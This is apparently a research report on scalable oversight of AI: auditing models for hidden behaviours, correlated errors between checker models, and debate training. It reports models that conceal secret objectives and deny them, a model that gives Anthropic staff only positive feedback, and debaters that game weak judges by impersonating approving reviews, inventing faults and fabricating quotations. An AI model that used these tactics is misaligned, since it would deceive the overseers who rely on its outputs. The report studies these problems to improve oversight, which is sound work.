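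One behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through conversation. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, much as the hiring test compares two names. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model with this behaviour and 14 of 16 on another.

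The AuditBench investigator knew that every model had something to find, but a real auditor doesn't know this, so a clean result may only mean that the auditor tried the wrong situations. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) had AI auditors invent coding tasks to see whether other models would cheat, and a panel of models scored the cheating from 1 to 10. For one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related test. Most of the increase across the pairings remained when the auditor received only a short summary of what that test was about. For a different pairing, giving the auditor some real code for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The targets were the same throughout, so the differences came from what the auditors were given.

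### Unable or unwilling to report

When a model denies that something influenced it, the denial may be false because the model is hiding the influence or because it can't detect it. Both denials can use the same words, but finding the influence requires a different method in each case.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, studied a model that could report its objective but didn't. They gave GPT-4.1 objectives to keep secret, such as booking flights only on American Airlines even when others were far cheaper. When asked directly, it always denied having a hidden objective. The researchers then trained it on 770 short examples of answering factual questions and truthfully saying whether the answers were right. None of the examples involved secret objectives, yet the trained model almost always admitted to having one when asked, and the F1 score for detecting hidden objectives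 this way rose from 0 to 0.98. In longer interviews, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

This worked because the objective was written in the model's instructions, so an honest model only had to repeat what it had read. The screening model's instructions don't include a preference for Lakisha over Greg. That preference presumably comes from training, and the model may be unable to detect it. The 63 résumés can't show whether the model fails to detect the influence or conceals it, because in either case it would leave race and gender out of its reasoning.

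Models can report some things they learned in training. Many of the AuditBench models readily admitted their behaviours before Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. But those behaviours were distinctive, and the researchers had instilled them with thousands of examples or documents. A preference that changes four hiring decisions in a hundred may be much harder for a model to recognise in itself.

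If a model can't report a bias, researchers may still find its cause inside the model. Karvonen and Marks recorded the internal activity of open models as they read texts about people of different races, and calculated the average difference in activity between the groups. They then shifted that part of the activity to the midpoint between the groups while the models screened résumés, and did the same for gender. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every case, and usually below one. This is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender were causing the gaps, and it doesn't rely on the models' own explanations. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, and researchers must already suspect a particular attribute to test for it.

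Honesty training could backfire if the screening model can't detect its own bias. The model would still deny that Greg's name mattered, and a judge who knew about the training would have more reason to believe the denial.

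## When the models share the same errors and biases

Suppose the model that recommended the new treatment didn't consider how ill the patients were at the start. A second copy of that model learned from the same data, so it may make the same mistake when it compares overall survival figures. As challenger, it might check the arithmetic and ask whether 200 patients are enough, but not question the assumption that the groups were equally ill. A judge may then trust the argument more because it held up under questioning.

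### The chance that both models miss a flaw

Suppose each model misses a fraction p of all flaws. If they missed flaws independently, both would miss a given flaw with probability p². The correlation r measures how far the actual probability exceeds p². It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two models always miss the same flaws.

Let X equal 1 when the respondent misses a flaw and 0 otherwise, and let Y do the same for the challenger. Each has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). XY equals 1 only when both miss the flaw, so its average is the chance that both miss it. That average is the product of the two separate averages plus the covariance, which here is r times the variance:

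P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The table applies this to two models that each miss 20% of flaws.

| Correlation r | Both miss the flaw | Share of the respondent's misses that the challenger catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 19.2% | 4% |

The last column equals (1 − p)(1 − r). With r = 0.6, for example, it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

A challenger's general record can therefore be misleading. This challenger finds 80% of all flaws whatever the value of r, but at r = 0.6 it finds only a third of the flaws the respondent missed, which are the ones that end up in the respondent's arguments. Developers have to test a challenger on the respondent's own mistakes to learn how useful it is.

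A single value of r also averages over many kinds of flaws. Two models might rarely make the same arithmetic mistakes but still share every assumption that was common in their training data.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly measured how strongly models' wrong answers and verdicts correlate, because unstated premises are hard to score. Their figures are only a rough guide to how often two models would overlook the same premise.

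In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same answer when both were wrong. On the smaller leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if errors were random. On the larger one, they matched 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% by chance.

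Matching errors are worse for oversight than differing ones, because when two models give different wrong answers, their disagreement shows that at least one of them is mistaken.

More accurate models gave the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. In the researchers' regression for the smaller leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so about 74% of the time. Coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for the probability a model gives to each option.

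Nobody has established why. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging despite their surface differences. Training may also remove careless errors first, leaving errors on the questions that mislead every model. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the effect too, since two accurate models that both gave the right answer would be counted as sharing an error.

Shared errors also distort judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, it overrated less accurate models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. A challenger with a false belief could do similar damage by attacking a sound argument.

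In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Their differences from the human ratings correlated between models at about 0.65. A second model would therefore probably err in the same direction as the first on Greg's résumé. Quirks in the human ratings may, however, explain some of the correlation.

Copies of one model are even more alike. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked the same model several times to judge which of two answers was better. The errors in its repeated verdicts had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Taking the majority of five verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of models from different families also did worse than judges with independent errors would have.

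Those repeated verdicts were all responses to the same prompt, whereas a challenger has a different task from the respondent. In the flawed mathematics problems described earlier, models reported many more of the flaws when they were told to check for errors. The correlation is therefore probably lower than 0.95 for a copy told to find fault.

### A second copy of the same model

A separate copy can also help because models treat an error differently depending on whose it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. In the simplest cases, the error was something like 1 + 1 = 3. Models corrected such errors in the user's message but often left them uncorrected in their own reply.

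Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and defines it as 1 minus the ratio of the two success rates. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65% (1 − 28/80). The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models that don't reason at length before answering.

These models could correct the errors but didn't. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, most of which are polished answers with no corrections. Models trained to reason at length, whose training includes many corrections, had little or no blind spot.

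This is a good argument for a separate challenger, but the 64.5% overstates how much one would help. Tsui inserted those errors, and many were mistakes the model would never have made. When a user's message contained errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A challenger might do better with explicit instructions to look for faults, but a fresh conversation can only help a model use knowledge it already has.

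*Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check wrong answers to medical questions about images. Each check took place in a fresh conversation that hid which model had written the answer. All six models still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

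These figures are adjusted for the possibility that some models' errors are harder for anyone to spot. A test on difficult mathematics in *Hard2Verify* (2025) shows why this adjustment is important. Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions. Gemini's result may therefore be due more to its errors being hard to spot than to a weakness in criticising itself.

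### A challenger from another family

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

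The gain from checking answers was smallest when a model checked its own and largest when the checker came from another model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from checking their own solutions because they have already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. So most of the errors left in a Qwen3 solution are ones that a Qwen3 model has already failed to catch.

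Pairing models from different families made much less difference in another study, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). The researchers had 15 models assess whether fixed claims were true, then compared families using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet both models accepted nearly the same share of false claims, 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

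The explanation lies in the general form of the formula, for models with different miss rates p₁ and p₂:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

A lower correlation reduces only the second term, and a less accurate challenger can cancel the benefit. The table assumes a respondent that misses 20% of flaws and combines the two measured correlations with made-up miss rates.

| Challenger | Misses | Correlation | Share of the respondent's misses that it catches |
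|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 51% |
| Another family | 20% | 0.26 | 59% |
| Another family, less accurate | 30% | 0.26 | 46% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 68% |

In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, none of the models wrote the claims, while the checkers in Lu and colleagues' study read solutions written by particular models. Cross-examination is more like Lu and colleagues' study, so using a model from a different family probably helps more than Gorbett and colleagues' figures suggest. Gorbett and colleagues also found that the share of false claims accepted by both models ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair, so developers would do better to test a particular pair than to choose models by company.

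Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They give two models a pair of statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their direct answers, depending on the dataset. In some of the remaining cases, both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as two correct answers.

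### Several challengers

If one challenger shares the respondent's errors, developers could add more challengers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people.

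For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine judges provided about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would provide only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%.

*SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, reports similar figures. Its 21 judges provided about 2.6 effective votes. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model. This panel did outperform each of its members.

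Effective votes measure the value of a majority, but a challenger may need only one good objection. Kohli's figures are more encouraging by that standard. A typical judge was wrong on about 325 of the 1,000 items, but all nine were wrong on only 51, so in roughly 84% of a typical judge's errors, at least one of the other eight had the right answer.

Adding challengers also produces many objections. All nine judges agreed on only 319 of the 1,000 items, so on the other 681 at least one judge would have objected to another's answer. Extra challengers help only if the final judge can tell which objections are right.

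### Critics with instructions to disagree

A challenger can also lead a model to change its answer, for better or worse. If Alice and Bob have to defend opposite answers until the end of a debate, neither can move towards the other's answer, but they may still share an assumption. For example, Bob could criticize the new treatment for its cost while both assume that the patients were comparable.

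Many other systems let models revise their answers after reading each other's. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied one in which a judge model scores two answers and a critic responds. The critic is encouraged to reach a different verdict. The judge then keeps or changes its scores, and the exchange continues for three rounds.

The researchers tested for four biases by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict:

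- For position bias, they swapped the order of the two answers.
- For verbosity bias, they made one answer longer without improving it.
- For bandwagon bias, they added a statement that most people preferred one answer.
- For what they call chain-of-thought bias, they had the judge reason through the task before assessing the answers.

They then counted how often the verdict stayed the same. On average, consistency fell sharply after the first round for all four biases and did not change significantly after that. The table gives the results for position bias on one of the two datasets.

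| Judge | Critic | Before discussion | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | 79.3% | 74.4% | 76.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.2% | 59.4% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Model without position bias | 79.3% | 81.7% | 83.1% |

Using a critic from another model family didn't prevent the drop, and one such pair had the largest drop in the table. The last row is different because the researchers used a Qwen model whose architecture was modified to remove position bias. This is good evidence that a challenger without a particular bias can reduce it in other models. But the researchers had to know about the bias in advance, and the method addressed only one of the four biases.

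Ma and colleagues interpret lower consistency as more bias, which is only partly justified. The measure counts every changed verdict, in either direction. A critic that always disagrees could make a judge more erratic without increasing its bias towards, say, the first answer. Counting the changes in each direction would separate erratic judging from bias, as in the comparison between Greg's and Lakisha's results.

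The researchers also tried a set-up without discussion, in which several models judged independently and another model read their judgments. Overall consistency stayed within about two percentage points of a single judge's. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own conclusion from four judgments, consistency under reordering rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on the second dataset. A model can therefore benefit from other models' opinions without discussion.

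### Groups that move towards agreement

Bias can also grow as models move toward agreement. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) studied groups in which each model receives the others' answers and updates its own. The mathematics comes from spin models, which physicists developed to explain how the tiny magnets in a material line up. Each magnet tends to point the same way as its neighbours, while heat makes it flip at random.

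In the version for language models, each one chooses between two options, scored +1 and −1. The group's average score is m, so 0 means an even split and 1 means that everyone chose the first option. A simplified form of the rule for the next round is:

new m = tanh((c × m + b) / T)

Here b is each model's own bias, and c is its tendency to conform multiplied by the number of other models it sees. T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

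The table shows a group with a slight bias (b/T = 0.1) under weak and strong conformity. In the first round, the models answer without seeing one another's answers.

| Round | Choose the favoured option, c/T = 0.5 | Choose the favoured option, c/T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 2 | 57% | 65% |
| 3 | 59% | 80% |
| 4 | 59% | 93% |
| 6 | 60% | 98% |

The change happens around c/T = 1. Below that value, the group stays close to its members' original bias. Above it, each round of agreement produces more agreement, and a slight preference becomes nearly unanimous. In small groups the change is gradual, because chance matters more.

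Okawa's experiments broadly followed this pattern. In one, models assigned sets of tasks, such as coordinating a security detail or arranging food, to Jane or John. In another, ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano built investment portfolios. At low temperatures, a modest initial preference for American shares became a strong consensus within one or two rounds.

Mixing models weakened the effect. On a choice between two options, average scores ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 for groups of a single model, compared with −0.5 to 0.2 for groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. Mixing temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance in both the investment task and a task of judging other models' answers.

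These remedies keep the group from settling on a bias, but they don't reveal where the bias came from. In the Jane and John experiment, the models saw only one another's choices, so there were no arguments to examine. A challenger that must always oppose the respondent avoids this drift toward a shared bias. In the management experiments described earlier, groups also produced better assumptions when some members had to attack a plan than when everyone sought consensus.

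### Hiding who gave which answer

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) examined how much models respond to the source of an answer. In their debates, each model saw its own previous answer and another model's, labeled by source. For cases where the two answers disagreed, the researchers compared how often the model switched with how often it kept its own answer.

Choi and colleagues tested five models on four sets of questions. In 18 of the 20 combinations, labels showing whose answer was whose made models favour the other's answer over their own. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the other model's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time, even though the other model was a copy of itself and so no more likely to be right. Without the labels, the figures were 51% and 49%.

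With the labels removed, Qwen2.5-32B was 64.3% less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one on the medical questions, but it was also 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong answer.

In Tsui's experiment, models failed to correct their own errors, while here they gave up their own answers too easily. In both cases, the apparent source changed how the model treated the same content. Cross-examination could therefore present the respondent's argument to the challenger as someone else's work and hide the debaters' identities from the judge. Anonymity can't help when both models hold the same false premise, because they then have no disagreement for the labels to distort.

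### Judging the evidence before the debate

In *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran debates on 100 cases, each with a question and several sources, one of which gave dangerous advice. Agents discussed the sources, and a separate model, the arbiter, read the discussion and decided what to recommend. The researchers kept the evidence the same and varied only the social setting: how many agents defended the dangerous source, whether one of them had a senior job title, and how certain they sounded.

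The table shows how often the arbiter adopted the dangerous advice when the agents and the arbiter were DeepSeek models.

| Setting | Three agents | Five agents | Five agents, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal status and balanced evidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority defends the dangerous advice | 68% | 100% | 2% |
| Its defender has a senior title | 14% | 86% | 0% |
| Its defenders sound certain | 33% | 100% | 0% |

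The researchers had assigned some agents to defend the dangerous source, so the results show how easily a lopsided debate can mislead an arbiter. They are weak evidence of how often models would reach dangerous conclusions on their own.

The remedy has three parts. The arbiter first decides from the sources alone, before reading the debate. It then reads a version of the debate without names, titles or expressions of certainty. Finally, it may abandon its first decision only if the debate contains verifiable evidence that it hadn't considered.

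The early commitment was the most important part. In a separate test of the components, the arbiter's highest rate of adopting the dangerous advice in any setting was 5% with the full method, 16% without the early commitment and 4% without the anonymity. The full method's highest rate in the main experiment was 2%, so differences of a few points probably mean little. Simply telling the arbiter to resist peer pressure worked badly. When the majority defended the dangerous advice, 81% of the arbiter's responses were in a form the software couldn't read.

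In Mao and colleagues' cases, a model that read the sources alone never adopted the dangerous advice, so debate could make its decision worse but had little room to improve it. These cases therefore favour early commitment, but cross-examination is most useful when the first reading rests on a hidden assumption.

The rule about new evidence could then do harm. Suppose an arbiter has seen all the survival figures in the treatment example, including those for mildly and severely ill patients, and has committed to the new treatment because its overall survival rate is higher. A challenger points out that this assumes the patients on each treatment were equally ill. The objection is correct, but it relies entirely on figures the arbiter has already considered, so an arbiter who applied the rule strictly would keep the wrong decision.

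## Whether rewarding a challenger yields real faults or invented ones

A challenger that is rewarded for winning can get the reward even when it finds nothing wrong with an argument. It can claim that a key step is false, and it wins whenever the judge believes the claim.

Under the usual reward rule, the respondent receives a reward r equal to the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the challenger receives 1 − r. If the respondent wins six of eight votes, it gets 0.75 and the challenger gets 0.25. Truth affects these rewards only through the judge's votes, so an invented fault earns the challenger as much as a real one if the judge finds both equally convincing. The table shows the consequences using made-up figures.

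| What the challenger does | Chance of a vote against the respondent |
|---|---|
| Agrees with the argument | 10% |
| Invents a fault | 25% |
| Points out a real fault | 80% |

The challenger does best by pointing out a real fault when it finds one and inventing a fault when it doesn't. If three quarters of the arguments are sound and the challenger finds every real fault, three quarters of its objections are invented. Agreeing would be the better choice only if a false objection made the judge trust the argument more.

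The respondent's incentives are much better, because a sound argument earns it 0.75 on average and a flawed one 0.20. The same game can therefore teach the respondent to reason correctly even while it teaches the challenger to invent faults.

### Training by debate

Researchers trained models to criticise before they trained them to debate. Elasky and colleagues credit Saunders and colleagues (2022) and the developers of CriticGPT (2024) with showing that critiques written by models help people find flaws in summaries and code. These critics also reported problems that didn't exist.

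Early debate training used reading-comprehension questions and often required a debater to defend the wrong answer. This training had not significantly raised judges' accuracy before *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which reported an improvement after training a model to debate against itself.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, reports a test with more capable models. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics in four steps.

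1. The model, as Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same model, as Bob, reads the solution and writes a critique.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. Alice receives the share of votes in her favour, and Bob receives the rest.

Training improves both roles but leaves the judge unchanged. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results of this training. For comparison, they also trained the model on the judge's votes without Bob, and on the correct answers.

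| Source of the reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a challenger | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a challenger | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on correct answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but concede that this is overconfident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

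The larger benefit came after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak. This matters in practice because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

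Late in the training without Bob, the judge had begun to accept flawed solutions, such as Alice's answer to a problem about a secretary typing letters. Letters numbered 1 to 9 arrive in order during the day, each going on top of a pile, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague knows only that letter 8 has been typed. In how many orders might the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice answered 128, assuming without saying so that letter 9 would be the first one typed after lunch. But the secretary might have typed it before lunch, or it might arrive partway through the afternoon, so the correct answer is 704.

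Alice's solution included an imaginary review in which "Bob can't find flaws" and the judge approves. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonations. The real judge repeated Alice's reasoning and accepted the answer.

### A missing premise and an invented error

In a transcript from the debate training, Bob exposes an assumption of the same kind. Alice had to minimise the product of two quantities that add up to 8. She showed that the first quantity can't be less than about 3.62, then calculated the product by assuming, without saying so, that this quantity could equal 3.62. Bob named the assumption and explained why it was false. The quantity can't actually go below about 3.82.

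Debate worked as intended here. The judge tried several ways to solve the problem and never found the answer, but it could check Bob's objection and ruled against Alice.

In another transcript, Alice correctly found the two values of x that turn three expressions into a geometric sequence, where each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. Bob claimed there was an "outcome-changing error" because Alice had contradicted herself in handling the case where the first term is zero. But Alice had checked that case separately. It gives the terms 0, 1 and 2/3, which can't form a geometric sequence because no multiple of 0 equals 1. The judge worked through the case and rejected the objection.

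The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations and don't report what share of Bob's objections were real. They describe two main strategies that Bob learned. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, which convinced the judge. He also quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether "numbers" included complex numbers, which sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority.

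Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, as the reward rule would predict. This happened whether his instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against Alice.

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the correct answers to train Bob in two ways. Bob became good at judging whether a solution was right when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. A challenger can therefore recognise a wrong answer and still be unable to persuade the judge.

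### Why the critiques had to be short

In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer text. Alice's accuracy collapsed. The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. Alice's peak accuracy was similar under all three limits.

Even short critiques contained tricks. In a blog post about the work, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers describe Bob using bold type and capital letters and insisting that Alice's solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. This attack works equally well on any solution, which may be why challengers learn it so easily in training. The researchers think a challenger will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict it.

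A word limit also restricts honest objections. A challenger can point out in a hundred words that the patients on a new treatment were less ill to begin with, but may need more to show a layperson how a subtle statistical error changes the result.

Bob behaved worse when the judge was weakened by being barred from reasoning before it answered and limited to replies of fewer than 50 words. He routinely made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted his claims. Letting Alice reply to the critique made the judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost up to the level of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, but her replies also contained accusations and words in all capitals.

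In a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues published the same year, Alice's counterpart became more accurate, but the challenger learned to win with spurious critiques, and the judge became less reliable over time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes this worse result mainly to the problems used. Wells and colleagues used an easier dataset that their model could mostly solve before training, and limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments), probably to leave it room to improve. The DeepMind team used harder problems and more capable models.

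This explanation is plausible, because a challenger facing mostly correct solutions has few real faults to find and earns more of its reward from invented ones. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the DeepMind challenger also dominated the game on the harder problems until the researchers limited its length. The explanation also suggests that as respondents improve and real faults become rarer, a larger share of the objections will be false unless judges become better at rejecting them.

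### When a challenger adds anything

Elasky and colleagues studied challengers that had no reward for winning and could agree with the respondent. They compared debate with a form of consultancy in which a single model defends an answer it chose. The table shows how much the challenger improved the judge's verdicts, in points of F1 averaged over correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

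| Debaters | Judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains are not statistically significant, and the first fell to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. In the three successful pairings, the challenger was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the other two, the challenger was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Because both conditions were missing from the same pairings, the experiment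 can't show whether either would be enough alone.

These challengers mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers, whereas Bob learned to invent faults in correct solutions. The models and tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that invented faults come largely from the reward for winning. Without that reward, a challenger may be too ready to endorse wrong answers.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, asked in 2026 whether the challenger needs training at all. For each of 28 coding, logic and proof problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. The researchers imitated training by selecting the solutions that scored best, and could separately select the critiques that did the most damage. In the full version, the respondent looks for the solution that survives its most damaging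 critique:

best solution = the s that maximises min over c of J(s, c)

Here J(s, c) is the judge's estimate of how likely solution s is to be correct after reading critique c. In the coding and proof problems, selecting solutions when the judge saw no critique raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique corrected this, but selecting the most damaging critiques did not significantly improve accuracy further.

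The DeepMind team, by contrast, considers it essential to train both sides together, because in its preliminary runs debate with a fixed, untrained challenger was no better than having no challenger. The strength of the training may explain the disagreement. Choosing the best of 10 or 20 solutions is mild pressure, whereas a respondent in a long training run has time to learn what a fixed challenger overlooks. Arcadia Alignment also acknowledges that its method could have missed a small benefit.

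One of its examples shows how a false claim can lead to a correct verdict. A program had to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point on a branching network. In the simplest case the critiques disagreed on, a central point has two neighbours, and the program's formula gives 6. One critique also got 6 and found no error there, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another critique wrongly said the answer was 4, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero, correctly rejecting the program.

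The correct answer is 5, which is the sum of one move to the first neighbour, one move back, and an average of three more to reach the other neighbour. The winning critique was right that the program fails in this case but wrong about the answer. It would still count as a success in a tally of correct verdicts, though a programmer who trusted it would replace one wrong number with another.

Invented faults can also discredit real ones. To save money, Arcadia Alignment didn't let the models reason privately before writing, so the judge often saw a challenger raise and withdraw several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. By then the judge had reason to be suspicious.

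### Resolving a disagreement instead of winning it

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes removing the reward for winning altogether, using a method borrowed from human mediation. Two expert models that have given different answers look for the premise, inference or sub-question that causes their disagreement. After each exchange, either expert can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then reads it and decides.

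The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that exactly one of the two experts had answered correctly. In the comparison debates, each expert had to defend its original answer throughout.

| Method | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two experts arguing separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |

Debate did about as well as choosing between the experts' two answers by coin toss. Disagreement resolution did better in 10 of 12 comparisons, but its results varied widely between pairs of experts. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, disagreement resolution scored 67.6%, compared with 54.6% when the experts argued separately. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it scored 56.5%, slightly below the 59.3% for separate arguments. Always accepting the stronger expert's answer in each pair would have scored 64.6% overall, but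 a judge wouldn't normally know which expert was stronger.

The judge had little influence on the result. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score therefore mostly measures how often the experts settled on the right answer. Most failures were what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both experts end up with a wrong answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 86% of its recorded decisions, and more than a third of all its decisions were changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

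With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, the collaborative method helped only the weakest judges, by 6.3 points on average. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with collaboration. Jiang and colleagues suggest that disagreement between the experts can give a capable judge useful information that is missing when they agree.

Searching for a crux is well suited to exposing hidden assumptions because it directs both models to the premise they disagree on. In the treatment example, one model might think the patients were comparable and the other might doubt it, and the discussion would make that premise explicit. But Jiang and colleagues scored only the final answers, not whether the models had found the right crux. The method also can't expose a false premise that both models share.

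### Arguing for what one doesn't believe

A challenger may have to attack a conclusion it would accept if asked. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether this makes the challenger less persuasive. They asked four models about moral dilemmas and other contested questions, several times and in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a consistent answer, and treated that answer as the model's belief.

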